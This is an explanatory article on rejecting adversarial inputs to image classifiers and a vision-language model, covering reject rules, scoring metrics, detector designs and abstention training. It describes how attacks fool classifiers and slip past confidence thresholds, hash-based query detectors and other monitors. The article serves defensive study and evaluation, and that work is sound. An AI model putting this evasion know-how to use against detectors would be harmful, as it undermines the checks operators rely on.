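# Rejecting adversarial inputs: detection, abstention and human review

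## What are adversarial inputs and reject options?

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. A clean input is one that nobody has tampered with. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. But Carlini and Wagner note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that adversarial inputs exist in nearly every domain that uses neural networks.

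Defenders can try to make the classifier answer correctly despite the alteration, or they can let it give no answer when an input looks suspicious and pass the case to a person. The option to give no answer is called the reject option ("reject" and "abstain" mean the same thing). C.-K. Chow published its basic rule in 1970, more than forty years before researchers began to fool neural networks in this way.

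### One picture, and how far the attacker may go

The standard illustration of an adversarial input comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They gave GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a photograph of a panda, then the same photograph with a faint pattern of noise added. The label changed from "panda", at 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", at 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the pictures. A person sees no difference between the two images. The noise changed each colour value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

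The pattern looks random but isn't. For every colour value, Goodfellow and colleagues computed which direction of change would increase the network's error, and moved the value by the same small amount ε in that direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the noise, x the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the error measure that its training minimises. Their explanation of why so little noise has such a large effect uses a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by εmn. This shift grows with the number of values, even though no single value moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

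The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, usually measured by L-infinity or L2 distance. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the picture by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

L2 and L-infinity budgets permit different attacks. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing three values from 0 to 1 gives almost the same L2 distance, 1.73, but an L-infinity distance of 1, the maximum possible. A defence that holds under one budget may fail under the other, and a real attacker need not stay within either.

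An attack is *targeted* if the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and *untargeted* if any wrong label will do.

### What the attacker knows

A detector scores how suspicious an input is and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. Its performance depends heavily on whether the attacker has prepared for it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases, each with its own test.

- A **zero-knowledge** attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the classifier alone. The evaluator runs a strong attack on the undefended classifier and counts how many of the resulting inputs the detector catches.
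- A **limited-knowledge** attacker knows the detector's design and how its makers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. The evaluator trains a substitute in the same way on other data, attacks that, and checks whether the results also fool the original. Often they do, a property known as transferability.
- A **perfect-knowledge** attacker has the detector's parameters as well, and searches for an input that fools classifier and detector together.

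An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector. Building one is difficult because the attacker needs a single mathematical objective that covers both fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and that a computer can optimise smoothly. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious objective often makes a detector look much stronger than it is, so a weak adaptive test can be almost as misleading as none. A detector that fails against a zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of it, will also fail against better-informed attackers, because they can run the same attack. Withstanding this attacker is little evidence that a detector will withstand the others.

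### Scoring a system that can say "don't know"

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the reject option as a rule based on a certainty score M(x) for the input x. If M(x) is at least some threshold t, the system returns the classifier's answer; otherwise it returns "don't know". The score may be the classifier's own confidence or come from a separate model.

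Several measures describe how such a system performs. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 clean inputs and 200 adversarial inputs that all fool the classifier, and the detector rejects 50 of the clean inputs and 80 of the adversarial ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly rejects | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| Detection rate | Share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects | 80 of 200, or 40% |
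| Bypass rate | Share of successful adversarial inputs that the detector accepts | 120 of 200, or 60% |
| Coverage | Share of all inputs that get an automatic answer | 1,070 of 1,200, or 89% |

Lowering coverage usually raises accuracy on the inputs the model still answers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a network that is right on about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images. If it answers only the 80% on which it is most confident, its accuracy rises to 99.5%.

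All of these figures depend on the threshold, which evaluators commonly set using only clean inputs. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) chose a threshold that would reject 5% of a reserved set of clean images. The same threshold rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of new clean images. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 50%.

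The AUC can make a detector look better than it would be in practice, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Against adaptive L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUC of 79%, but it caught only 39% of the attacks at a 5% false-positive rate and 22% at a 1% rate.

The strictest measure is robust accuracy with detection. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) defines its complement, the robust risk. A system earns credit for an input only if it classifies the clean version correctly and, for every change within the budget, either classifies the altered version correctly or rejects it. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, so a system that rejects everything scores zero. However, the measure doesn't penalize a system when an attacker makes it reject inputs it would otherwise have classified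 correctly, though the people who review the rejected cases would certainly notice.

### Chow's rule, and what an attacker does to it

Chow sets the rejection threshold using the penalties for wrong answers and rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives a modern version, in which the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and a fixed amount c, between 0 and 0.5, for a rejection. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p, so rejecting is better when p is below 1 − c.

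If an error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of 0.2, then c = 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. For a hundred inputs with p = 0.7, answering them all produces about 30 errors and a total penalty of about 30, while rejecting them all gives a penalty of 20, so the system should reject. With p = 0.9, the penalty for answering falls to about 10, and the system should answer. The ceiling on c is 0.5 because, with two classes, random guessing has an average penalty of 0.5, so rejecting at a higher penalty would be worse than guessing.

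No rule can do better on average than Chow's rule if p is the true probability, but a classifier's confidence is only an estimate of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study using remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, consider the rule inappropriate for estimated scores. Those errors are accidental, but an attacker can choose the error.

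Under the 0.8 threshold, the untouched panda photograph goes to a person, because the network labels it correctly but with only 57.7% confidence. The altered photograph is accepted as a gibbon at 99.3%. To reject it, c would have to be 0.007 or less, meaning that a review costs less than a hundredth of what a mistake does.

An attack that pushes an image towards a wrong class also raises the classifier's confidence in that class, so ordinary attacks tend to get past a confidence threshold even when they weren't designed to. Pang and colleagues measured this on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, with a threshold that discarded at most 5% of the correctly classified images. The reject option raised accuracy on clean images from 95.4% to 98.4%, but accuracy on attacked images was 0.22% without it and 0.18% with it.

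Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked the confidence score itself. With a budget of 8/255, 99.4% of the successful attacks got past the threshold, and the AUC was 2.7%. An AUC that far below 50% means that the adversarial images nearly always scored as more trustworthy than the clean ones.

The attacker doesn't need to change any answers, either. Galil and El-Yaniv altered images to move those a network classified correctly towards the boundary between classes, and those it misclassified away from it, without letting any cross. Accuracy didn't change, so monitoring it would not have revealed the attack. But in their strongest test, about 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) distinguishes over-confidence attacks, which get wrong answers accepted, from under-confidence attacks, which get right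 answers rejected. If people review the rejected cases, an under-confidence attack can overload them with work.

Training the classifier on attacked images, a defence known as adversarial training, does not reliably help either. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many versions of this defence and found several that made the classifier harder to fool but made its confidence a worse guide to its mistakes.

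### Three reasons to reject

Chow's rule deals with ambiguous inputs, which could plausibly belong to more than one class, like a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. More training data may not help, because the input may lack the information needed to decide.

Novelty is a different problem, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes as an input falling where there was little or no training data. For example, a classifier of chest X-rays might receive a picture of a foot. A classifier can be very confident about such an input without any basis. Most classifiers learn only which class goes with which input, not how common each kind of input is, so detecting novelty usually requires a separate model of the training data.

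Tampering is the third reason, and its classification is disputable. Hendrickx and colleagues file adversarial examples under novelty. Goodfellow and colleagues lend this some support by describing adversarial inputs as points that would rarely occur naturally. But Carlini and Wagner, after defeating ten detectors, concluded that the properties people had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. It seems safer to treat tampering separately. The altered panda was not ambiguous by the network's own score, and its difference from an ordinary photograph was too small for anyone to see. Tampering is also the only one of the three reasons that involves someone working to remove the warning signs.

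### Reject the tampered or the misclassified?

For a standard classifier, rejecting adversarial inputs is much the same as rejecting the inputs it will get wrong, because a competent attack succeeds almost every time. Pang and colleagues point out that this is no longer true after adversarial training. Their adversarially trained classifier correctly labelled 53.6% of attacked images and 82.7% of clean ones. A perfect detector of tampering would reject the attacked images that this classifier labels correctly and accept the 17% of clean images that it gets wrong.

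They conclude that a system should reject any input it is likely to misclassify, whatever the cause, and they train their rejector to do that. This is hard to dispute if correct answers are the only aim, but a tampered input is also evidence of an attack, which an operator would want to know about even when the attack fails.

The choice affects how to read the results. False-positive rate and detection rate are based on the assumption that the detector's job is to separate clean inputs from adversarial ones. Robust accuracy with detection counts a correct answer and a rejection equally when the input has been altered. Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoid the question by testing only on successful attacks, so every adversarial input in their test is also misclassified.

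### From input to decision

In the complete system, the classifier computes an answer for each input and the detector computes a score. If the score is on the safe side of the threshold, the system returns the answer without human review. Otherwise the system defers, meaning it withholds the answer and passes the case, ideally with an explanation, to a reviewer who decides it.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this arrangement with plain human oversight, in which a person checks the machine's predictions and accepts or overrules them. People are usually the slowest part of such a system and cannot check everything, so it is practical to have a detector select what they review. However, the reviewer then never sees an adversarial input that the detector misses.

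Chow's rule represents human review with a single number, c, the fixed penalty for rejecting an input. It ignores whether the reviewer then gets the case right, whereas rules for "learning to defer" account for the reviewer's errors. These errors can come from trusting the machine too little or too much. Punzi and colleagues describe reviewers who trust a machine less with every mistake they see it make, and others who follow it even when it is obviously wrong.

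## How does a detector decide that an input is suspicious?

Most of the basic detector designs date from 2017 to 2020. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) showed that many of them share a structure. They leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute a score from the numbers that one or more of its layers produce for an input. The designs use different scores, each based on an assumption about how adversarial inputs differ from clean ones.

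Detectors also differ in their training data. *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) distinguishes supervised detectors, which learn from attacked inputs, from unsupervised ones, which need only clean inputs. A supervised detector may miss attacks unlike those it learned from. An unsupervised detector avoids this problem, but it can only measure how unusual an input is, and many unusual inputs are harmless.

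### Confidence and energy

The score that takes the least computation is the classifier's own confidence, the largest probability in its output. The network already produces this number, so the detector adds almost no computation, and an operator can set the threshold using only clean inputs. The method relies on adversarial inputs producing low confidence, but Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results showed that ordinary attacks violate this assumption.

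Energy uses the same output one step earlier. Before it computes probabilities, the network gives each class k a raw score z_k, known as a logit. The energy is

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

and a detector rejects inputs whose energy is too high. Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on their size. Logits of 12, 2 and 2 give the top class a probability of 99.99%, and so do logits of 2, −8 and −8. But the energies are about −12 and −2, so a threshold between them would reject only the second input. Energy is as cheap as confidence, and it is useful for novel inputs that provide little evidence for any class. It assumes that adversarial inputs are like that too. However, an attacker who pushes up the logit of a wrong class lowers the energy at the same time.

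### A second network trained on attacks

In 2017 Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to one of the classifier's layers and trained it to tell clean inputs from attacked ones. This second network's score is its estimate of how likely an input is to be an attack, and the defender can set the threshold to give a tolerable false-positive rate. Training takes nearly all the computation, because the defender has to generate thousands of attacked inputs, and running the extra network afterwards adds little.

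This design assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the training set. According to *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019), Metzen's accuracy ranged from 79% to 97%, with an average of 87%, when the training and test attacks were the same, and was much lower when they differed. Other researchers added "adversarial" to the classifier as an extra class. Aldahdooh and colleagues say this requires training the whole model from scratch and makes it less accurate.

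### Distance from clean data

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and uses them to predict the class. Pictures of the same class tend to have similar features. A distance-based detector rejects inputs whose features lie far from those of clean training pictures. This method relies on attacks changing the predicted class without making the picture's features similar to those of genuine members of that class.

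The best-known version comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much clean examples normally vary:

M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

Here f(x) is the list of features for input x, and μ_c is the average of those lists over the training examples of class c. Σ is the covariance matrix, shared by all classes, which measures how much each feature varies around its class average and how much the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks distances in directions where clean examples vary a lot and stretches them in directions where they hardly vary. M(x) is minus the squared distance to the nearest class, so a very negative score is suspicious.

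Suppose there are two classes, cats and dogs, and two features. Four training cats have the features (0, 1.5), (0, 2.5), (4, 1.5) and (4, 2.5), so the cat mean is (2, 2). Four training dogs have (0, 5.5), (0, 6.5), (4, 5.5) and (4, 6.5), so the dog mean is (2, 6). In both classes, the first feature always differs from its mean by 2 and the second by 0.5, and the two vary independently. The shared covariance matrix therefore has the variances 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared Mahalanobis distance between an input and a class mean is the squared difference in the first feature divided by 4, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.25.

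The operator decides to reject 5% of clean inputs. If the features in each class follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, 5% of clean inputs have a squared distance above 5.99 from their class mean, which puts the threshold at −5.99. Real features follow this distribution only roughly, so setting the threshold on held-out clean inputs is safer, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did.

Two new pictures arrive:

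| Features | Ordinary distance to cat mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to cats | Squared Mahalanobis distance to dogs | M(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 3 | 2.25 | 66.25 | −2.25 | Accept |
| (2, 3.5) | 1.5 | 9 | 25 | −9 | Reject |

The rejected picture is closer to the cat mean in Euclidean distance, but it differs from that mean in a direction in which cats hardly vary. A classifier built from the same two distributions would label it a cat with 99.97% confidence, because confidence only compares cats with dogs and the picture is far more like a cat than a dog. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for measuring distance instead of confidence.

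"A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks" adds two refinements to the Mahalanobis score, M. The first changes the input slightly in the direction that raises its score, which separated clean inputs from abnormal ones more clearly in the paper's tests. The second computes M at several layers and takes a weighted sum. A novelty test used photographs of house numbers as inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Confidence caught 32% of the house numbers, the basic Mahalanobis score 55%, and the score with both refinements 96%.

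The weights for the layers come from a small model fitted to clean and attacked images, so the full method is partly supervised. On a CIFAR-10 classifier it had an AUC of 95.8% against an attack by Carlini and Wagner and 91.6% against one called DeepFool. When Lee and colleagues fitted the weights using only the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, these figures fell to 93.9% and 78.1%. In the same test, an older detector, which combined confidence with the density of clean examples around the input, was also fitted to the one-step attack. Against a version of that attack that takes several smaller steps, it had an AUC of 16%, which means it usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

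The Mahalanobis detector takes few resources to run because it stores only the class means and one matrix per layer, although the nudge needs an extra backward pass through the network. It is less clear why the method works. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) replaced the class means with a single mean for all the training data, and the simplified score detected attacks about as well as the original. The method's success may therefore have little to do with closeness to a particular class, which is the intuition behind the cat-and-dog example.

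#### Nearest neighbours

A detector can also compare an input with individual training examples. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed in 2018, finds the closest training examples at each layer of the network. If too few of them have the predicted label, the system rejects the input. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues computed a similar "authenticity score" from the neighbours at a single layer. The score filtered out most of the wrong answers caused by attackers who didn't know about it.

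This approach doesn't require the features of a class to follow a bell-shaped distribution, but it still assumes that clean inputs have suitable neighbours and adversarial inputs don't. The system must also store the training set and search it for every new input, at every layer it monitors.

#### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The arrangement of an input's neighbours can show that it is adversarial when their distance from it does not. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a normal point and an adversarial one that each have 50 neighbours nearby, at the same average distance and with the same estimated density. None of those measures can separate the two points, but their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) differs, at 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

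LID measures how quickly new neighbours appear as the search radius grows. Doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, while doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight, so faster growth indicates more dimensions. If r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours, the estimate is

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ_i log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from an input give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 1.7. The LID rises to about 7.6 if the distances are 3, 3.4, 3.7 and 4, because most of the neighbours are then almost as far away as the farthest one.

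Ma and colleagues assumed that clean data lie on a low-dimensional surface within a much higher-dimensional space. An attacker can alter every pixel, so the altered image tends to lie just off that surface, where its neighbours come from several surfaces and together span more dimensions. To limit computation, they searched for neighbours in small random samples of the data, and found that samples of 100 examples and neighbourhoods of 20 were enough.

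They then trained a classifier on the LID values from all layers, using clean, attacked and randomly noisy images. They labelled the noisy images as harmless so that the detector wouldn't learn to reject every imperfect image. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found LID ineffective when the attacker had built the adversarial inputs on a different network. This is a serious gap because an attacker without access to the real classifier would do this.

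### Disagreement after a transformation

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observed in *Feature Squeezing* that a picture contains far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker room to hide changes. They remove some of the detail, run the classifier again, and reject the input if the answer changes a lot.

They used two kinds of squeezing. Reducing the colour depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, and smoothing blends each pixel with others. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) explains that reducing the colour depth removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The noise in the panda picture shifted each value by 0.007. With 16 levels, spaced 0.067 apart, only about one value in ten ends up at a different level after rounding, but each of those moves by a full step.

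The score is the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) between the classifier's probabilities before and after squeezing. Suppose a classifier gives an altered picture a 2% probability of being a panda and 98% of being a gibbon, and squeezing changes these to 70% and 30%. The score is 0.68 + 0.68 = 1.36, out of a maximum of 2. For a clean picture whose probabilities change from 95% and 5% to 93% and 7%, the score is 0.04.

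Xu and colleagues combined several squeezers and, with a false-positive rate of about 5%, detected 98% of attacks on handwritten digits and 85% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They tested eleven kinds of attack, none of which used knowledge of the defence. The method needs no retraining, only an extra run of the classifier for each squeezer. It assumes that squeezing destroys adversarial changes but preserves the evidence for the true class. An attacker who knows about the defence can break this assumption by searching for changes that survive the squeezing.

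MagNet, another detector from 2017, replaces the fixed squeezers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce clean pictures from a compressed version. It treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of tampering.

### Anomalies across several layers

In the last layers of a network, a successful adversarial input can look just like a member of the attacker's target class. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) therefore also examined earlier layers, where more traces of the original image may remain. They assumed that an attack that looks normal in the last layers will look unusual in an earlier one.

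Deep Neural Rejection trains a separate support vector machine (SVM) on the features from each of three network layers. Each SVM stores some of its training examples as prototypes and scores an input by its similarity to them. Similarity falls towards zero with distance, so an input far from all the prototypes gets a low score for every class. With ten classes, the three SVMs produce 30 scores, and a fourth SVM combines these into a final score for each class. The system rejects the input unless the highest final score is above the threshold, which Sotgiu and colleagues set so that the system rejects 10% of clean inputs.

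Training the detector requires no attacked inputs. In tests with attackers who knew about it, the detector did slightly better than an earlier version that used only the last layer, but large enough changes to the input still defeated it.

Sotgiu and colleagues presented the method as less demanding than its rivals, partly because one rival, Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, compares each input with the entire training set. But the saving was modest. Crecchi and colleagues counted 25,555 prototypes across the four SVMs in a CIFAR-10 version trained on 10,000 images. The combining SVM had kept all 10,000 of its training examples.

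FADER, their faster version, replaces each SVM with a small network that computes

score = Σ_i w_i exp(−‖z − z_i‖² / γ_i) + b

where z is the input's features at that layer, the z_i are the prototypes, γ_i sets how far the influence of each one reaches, and the weights w_i and the constant b turn the similarities into a score. An SVM must pick its prototypes from the training examples, and its training procedure determines how many it needs. In FADER the designer fixes the number in advance, and training moves the prototypes to wherever they are most useful. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the 25,555 prototypes to about 1,000. Detection under attack stayed about the same, but accuracy on clean images slipped from 91.3% to 89.2%. For the single-layer detector the reduction was from 5,257 prototypes to 100, with a loss of only 0.4 points.

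Aldahdooh and colleagues argued that detectors like Deep Neural Rejection are little more than second copies of the original classifier. Their own detector processes the features of each layer further before scoring them. It caught at least 89.8% of every kind of attack they tried except projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps, for which the minimum was about 65%. These rates come from a threshold that also rejected 10% of clean images, which is already a heavy burden for whoever reviews the rejections.

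### Unusual feature attributions

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input or network contributed to an answer. SHAP does this with Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing the credit for a result among the players. Fidel and colleagues applied it to the 64 neurons in the layer just before a CIFAR-10 classifier's output. They calculated how strongly each neuron pushed the answer towards or away from each of the ten classes, which gave a signature of 640 numbers for every image. They passed this signature to a second network trained to recognise attacks; explaining a rejection to a person is a separate task.

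The reasoning behind this method is that a classifier relies on both robust features, such as the wheels of a car, which a small change to the picture can't remove, and faint patterns, which help the classifier but are easy to alter. An attack mostly changes the faint patterns, so the classifier's answer should then rest on an unusual mixture of evidence. In one example, the signatures of ordinary cars had five distinctive rows. After an attack changed the classifier's answer from "automobile" to "cat", two of those rows remained alongside part of the pattern typical of cats.

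The detector reached an AUC of 96.6%. When Fidel and colleagues left each attack out of training in turn and tested the detector on it, the AUC was almost unchanged at 96.5%. They took this as a sign that they had found an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. That seems premature, because several of the attacks are similar, and the detector could still learn from the others when one was left out.

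The method needs more data and computation than many other detectors, because it trains on a large set of attacked images and then runs a SHAP calculation on every input. Fidel and colleagues left attacks designed to evade their detector for future work, noting that these would be awkward to build because an attacker can't simply follow gradients through the SHAP calculation.

### Sparse features in a vision-language model

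Older detectors protect classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers. A vision-language model takes a picture and produces free text, so a detector has no short list of class probabilities to check. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector that looks inside these models for features associated with attacks.

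A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the numbers inside a model from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. The SAEgis team inserted autoencoders into Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. Each had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at once, and learned from 500,000 samples without any attacks. The team then showed the model 800 clean and 100 attacked images and scored each feature i on each image x:

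score_i(x) = max_t a_{i,t} · log(1 + n_i)

The model divides an image into patches called image tokens. a_{i,t} is how strongly feature i responds to token t, and n_i is the number of tokens it responds to. The team subtracted each feature's average score on clean images from its average score on attacked images, and kept the 256 features with the largest differences.

SAEgis counts how many of the 256 features are active on each token of a new image and averages the counts over the image. It flags the image as suspicious if the average exceeds a threshold, set so that only 2% of 100 reserved clean images exceed it. The strongest version averages the counts from three layers. The autoencoders have to be trained once, but the method otherwise adds little overhead and doesn't change the original model.

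The team tested the detector on 100 clean and 100 attacked images at a time, drawn from two collections of ordinary pictures and one of medical images. When the detector was built and tested with images from the same collection, the three-layer version caught 97% of attacks on average. The false-positive rate works out at about 2%, as intended.

When the detector was built on one collection of images and tested on another, it still caught 96% of attacked images, but its false-positive rate rose to about 8% on average. The 2% target for false positives holds only while the clean images resemble those used to set the threshold. In the worst case, a detector built on medical images rejected 22 of 100 clean ordinary pictures. A version using a single layer, built on ordinary pictures, rejected 41 of 100 clean medical images. A simpler detector, which compared the model's internal state with the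 averages for clean and attacked images, rejected about 95 of 100 clean images in one test across collections.

Individual layers had difficulty detecting new attacks. The team selected features using an attack from 2023 and tested them on a stronger one from 2025. On one collection of ordinary images, one of the three layers, a late one, caught only 35% of the attacks, while the earliest vision layer caught 91% and all three together caught 99%. The early layer probably did better than the late one because different attacks change a picture's overall meaning in different ways but leave similar fine textures, which early layers pick up.

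The assumption is that attacks activate a recognisable set of features across many kinds of picture, and the overlap between the features from different collections supports this. Reconstruction error, the signal MagNet uses, was useless here because it barely differed between clean and attacked images. None of the attacks tested was designed to avoid the 256 features.

### Repeated similar queries

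All these detectors examine one input at a time. A stateful detector keeps a record of earlier inputs and looks for signs that someone is searching for an attack.

A stateful detector compares each query with earlier ones to catch black-box attackers, who can't see inside the classifier and learn only from its answers. Such an attacker submits a picture, checks the answer, changes the picture slightly and repeats, often tens of thousands of times. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for these runs of nearly identical queries. Its detector uses a trained network to reduce each query to a short list of numbers, then measures the distance to the most similar queries in its memory. If the distance is too small, the detector raises an alarm, and the operator can reject the query or ban the account.

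The method assumes that an attacker has to send many similar queries to the target system. An attacker who builds the adversarial input on a substitute model and sends only the final input does not produce this series of queries.

Comparing every query with the stored ones takes a lot of computation. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, pointed out that the original detector had run only on small datasets, and that it cleared its memory after each alarm and so missed most of an attacker's queries. Their system, Blacklight, rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into short segments and converts each segment into a compact code called a hash. It then counts how many hashes match those of earlier queries from any account. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) credits Blacklight with reducing the success rate of some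 leading attacks to 0%.

Harmless queries can also resemble each other. A security camera, for instance, sends almost the same picture all day. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies the resulting false alarms as a basic weakness of comparing queries one by one.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) propose a two-phase detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. The first phase finds groups of similar queries, much as Blacklight does. It adds a secret offset to the pixel values, rounds them coarsely and partly at random, and compares randomly chosen segments with those in its memory. For CIFAR-10, it samples 45 segments and counts a query as similar if more than 33 match. It uses randomness because hashes are easy to fool. The researchers got an attack past Blacklight by changing one pixel in every segment.

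Groups of at least 15 similar queries go on to the second phase, which uses the soft labels, the probabilities the classifier gave each class. The detector tracks the probability of the class predicted for the first query across the group. In pictures from a fixed camera, this probability should vary without a pattern. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probability tends to drift. The detector applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether values in a series depend on earlier ones, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.025. In a tuning experiment, this threshold caught every attack sequence of 15 queries and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless sequences.

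The clearest comparison used 100 sequences of each of four kinds, with 50 queries in each sequence. The attacks were of five types, only one of which had served to tune the detector. For ImageNet pictures, the number of sequences flagged was:

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Random images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
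| One image with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

In another experiment, the two-phase detector found essentially all of the attack queries hidden among thousands of harmless ones. Its average false positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight's default settings. However, Lee, Fang and Chang define this rate both as the share of harmless queries flagged and as the share of flagged queries that were harmless. In a stream of 7,000 harmless queries and 50 attack queries, a rate of 6% would give a reviewer 420 false alarms to check under the first definition and about three under the second.

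The detector needs about 25 megabytes of memory and no graphics processor. It handled roughly 30,000 ImageNet queries in two and a half minutes, and on average identified an attack within 45 queries.

To simulate an adaptive attacker, Lee, Fang and Chang used OARS, a method that probes a stateful detector to learn how much random noise will make queries look unrelated. OARS produced no successful attack against the first phase within 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, it succeeded for 35% or 55% of images, depending on the underlying attack. The researchers accept that this doesn't rule out a successful attack, but argue that evading the first phase would take so much noise that the attack would lose its purpose. They don't report trying to fool the second phase. An attacker might try to do so by mixing in harmless variants of the same picture to disguise the drift.

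## How is a classifier trained to abstain under attack?

Most of these detectors work on a classifier whose training took no account of rejection. Another approach is to build abstention into the training, usually by extending adversarial training, which solves

min_w E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

For each training image x with correct label y, an attack searches within the budget ε for the change δ that most increases the loss L, a measure of the classifier's error. Training then adjusts the classifier's parameters w to reduce the loss on the altered image.

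### Low confidence as a training target

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to be confident in the correct label everywhere within the budget, but not how to treat inputs outside it. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) showed that this training carries over poorly to other attacks. Among test images with at least one version within the budget that passes a confidence threshold, they measured the share with an accepted version that is given the wrong label. For an adversarially trained classifier on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, this error was 56% at the budget used in training, 88% at twice that budget and 99% under an L2 attack.

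Their alternative, CCAT, teaches the classifier to lose confidence as an image moves away from the original:

1. Leave half of each training batch clean and attack the other half. The attack looks for the change that gives the highest confidence to any wrong class, because that is what would get past a threshold.
2. Give each attacked image a target that mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all K classes: target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.
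3. Adjust the classifier so that its probabilities move towards the targets.
4. After training, set the confidence threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

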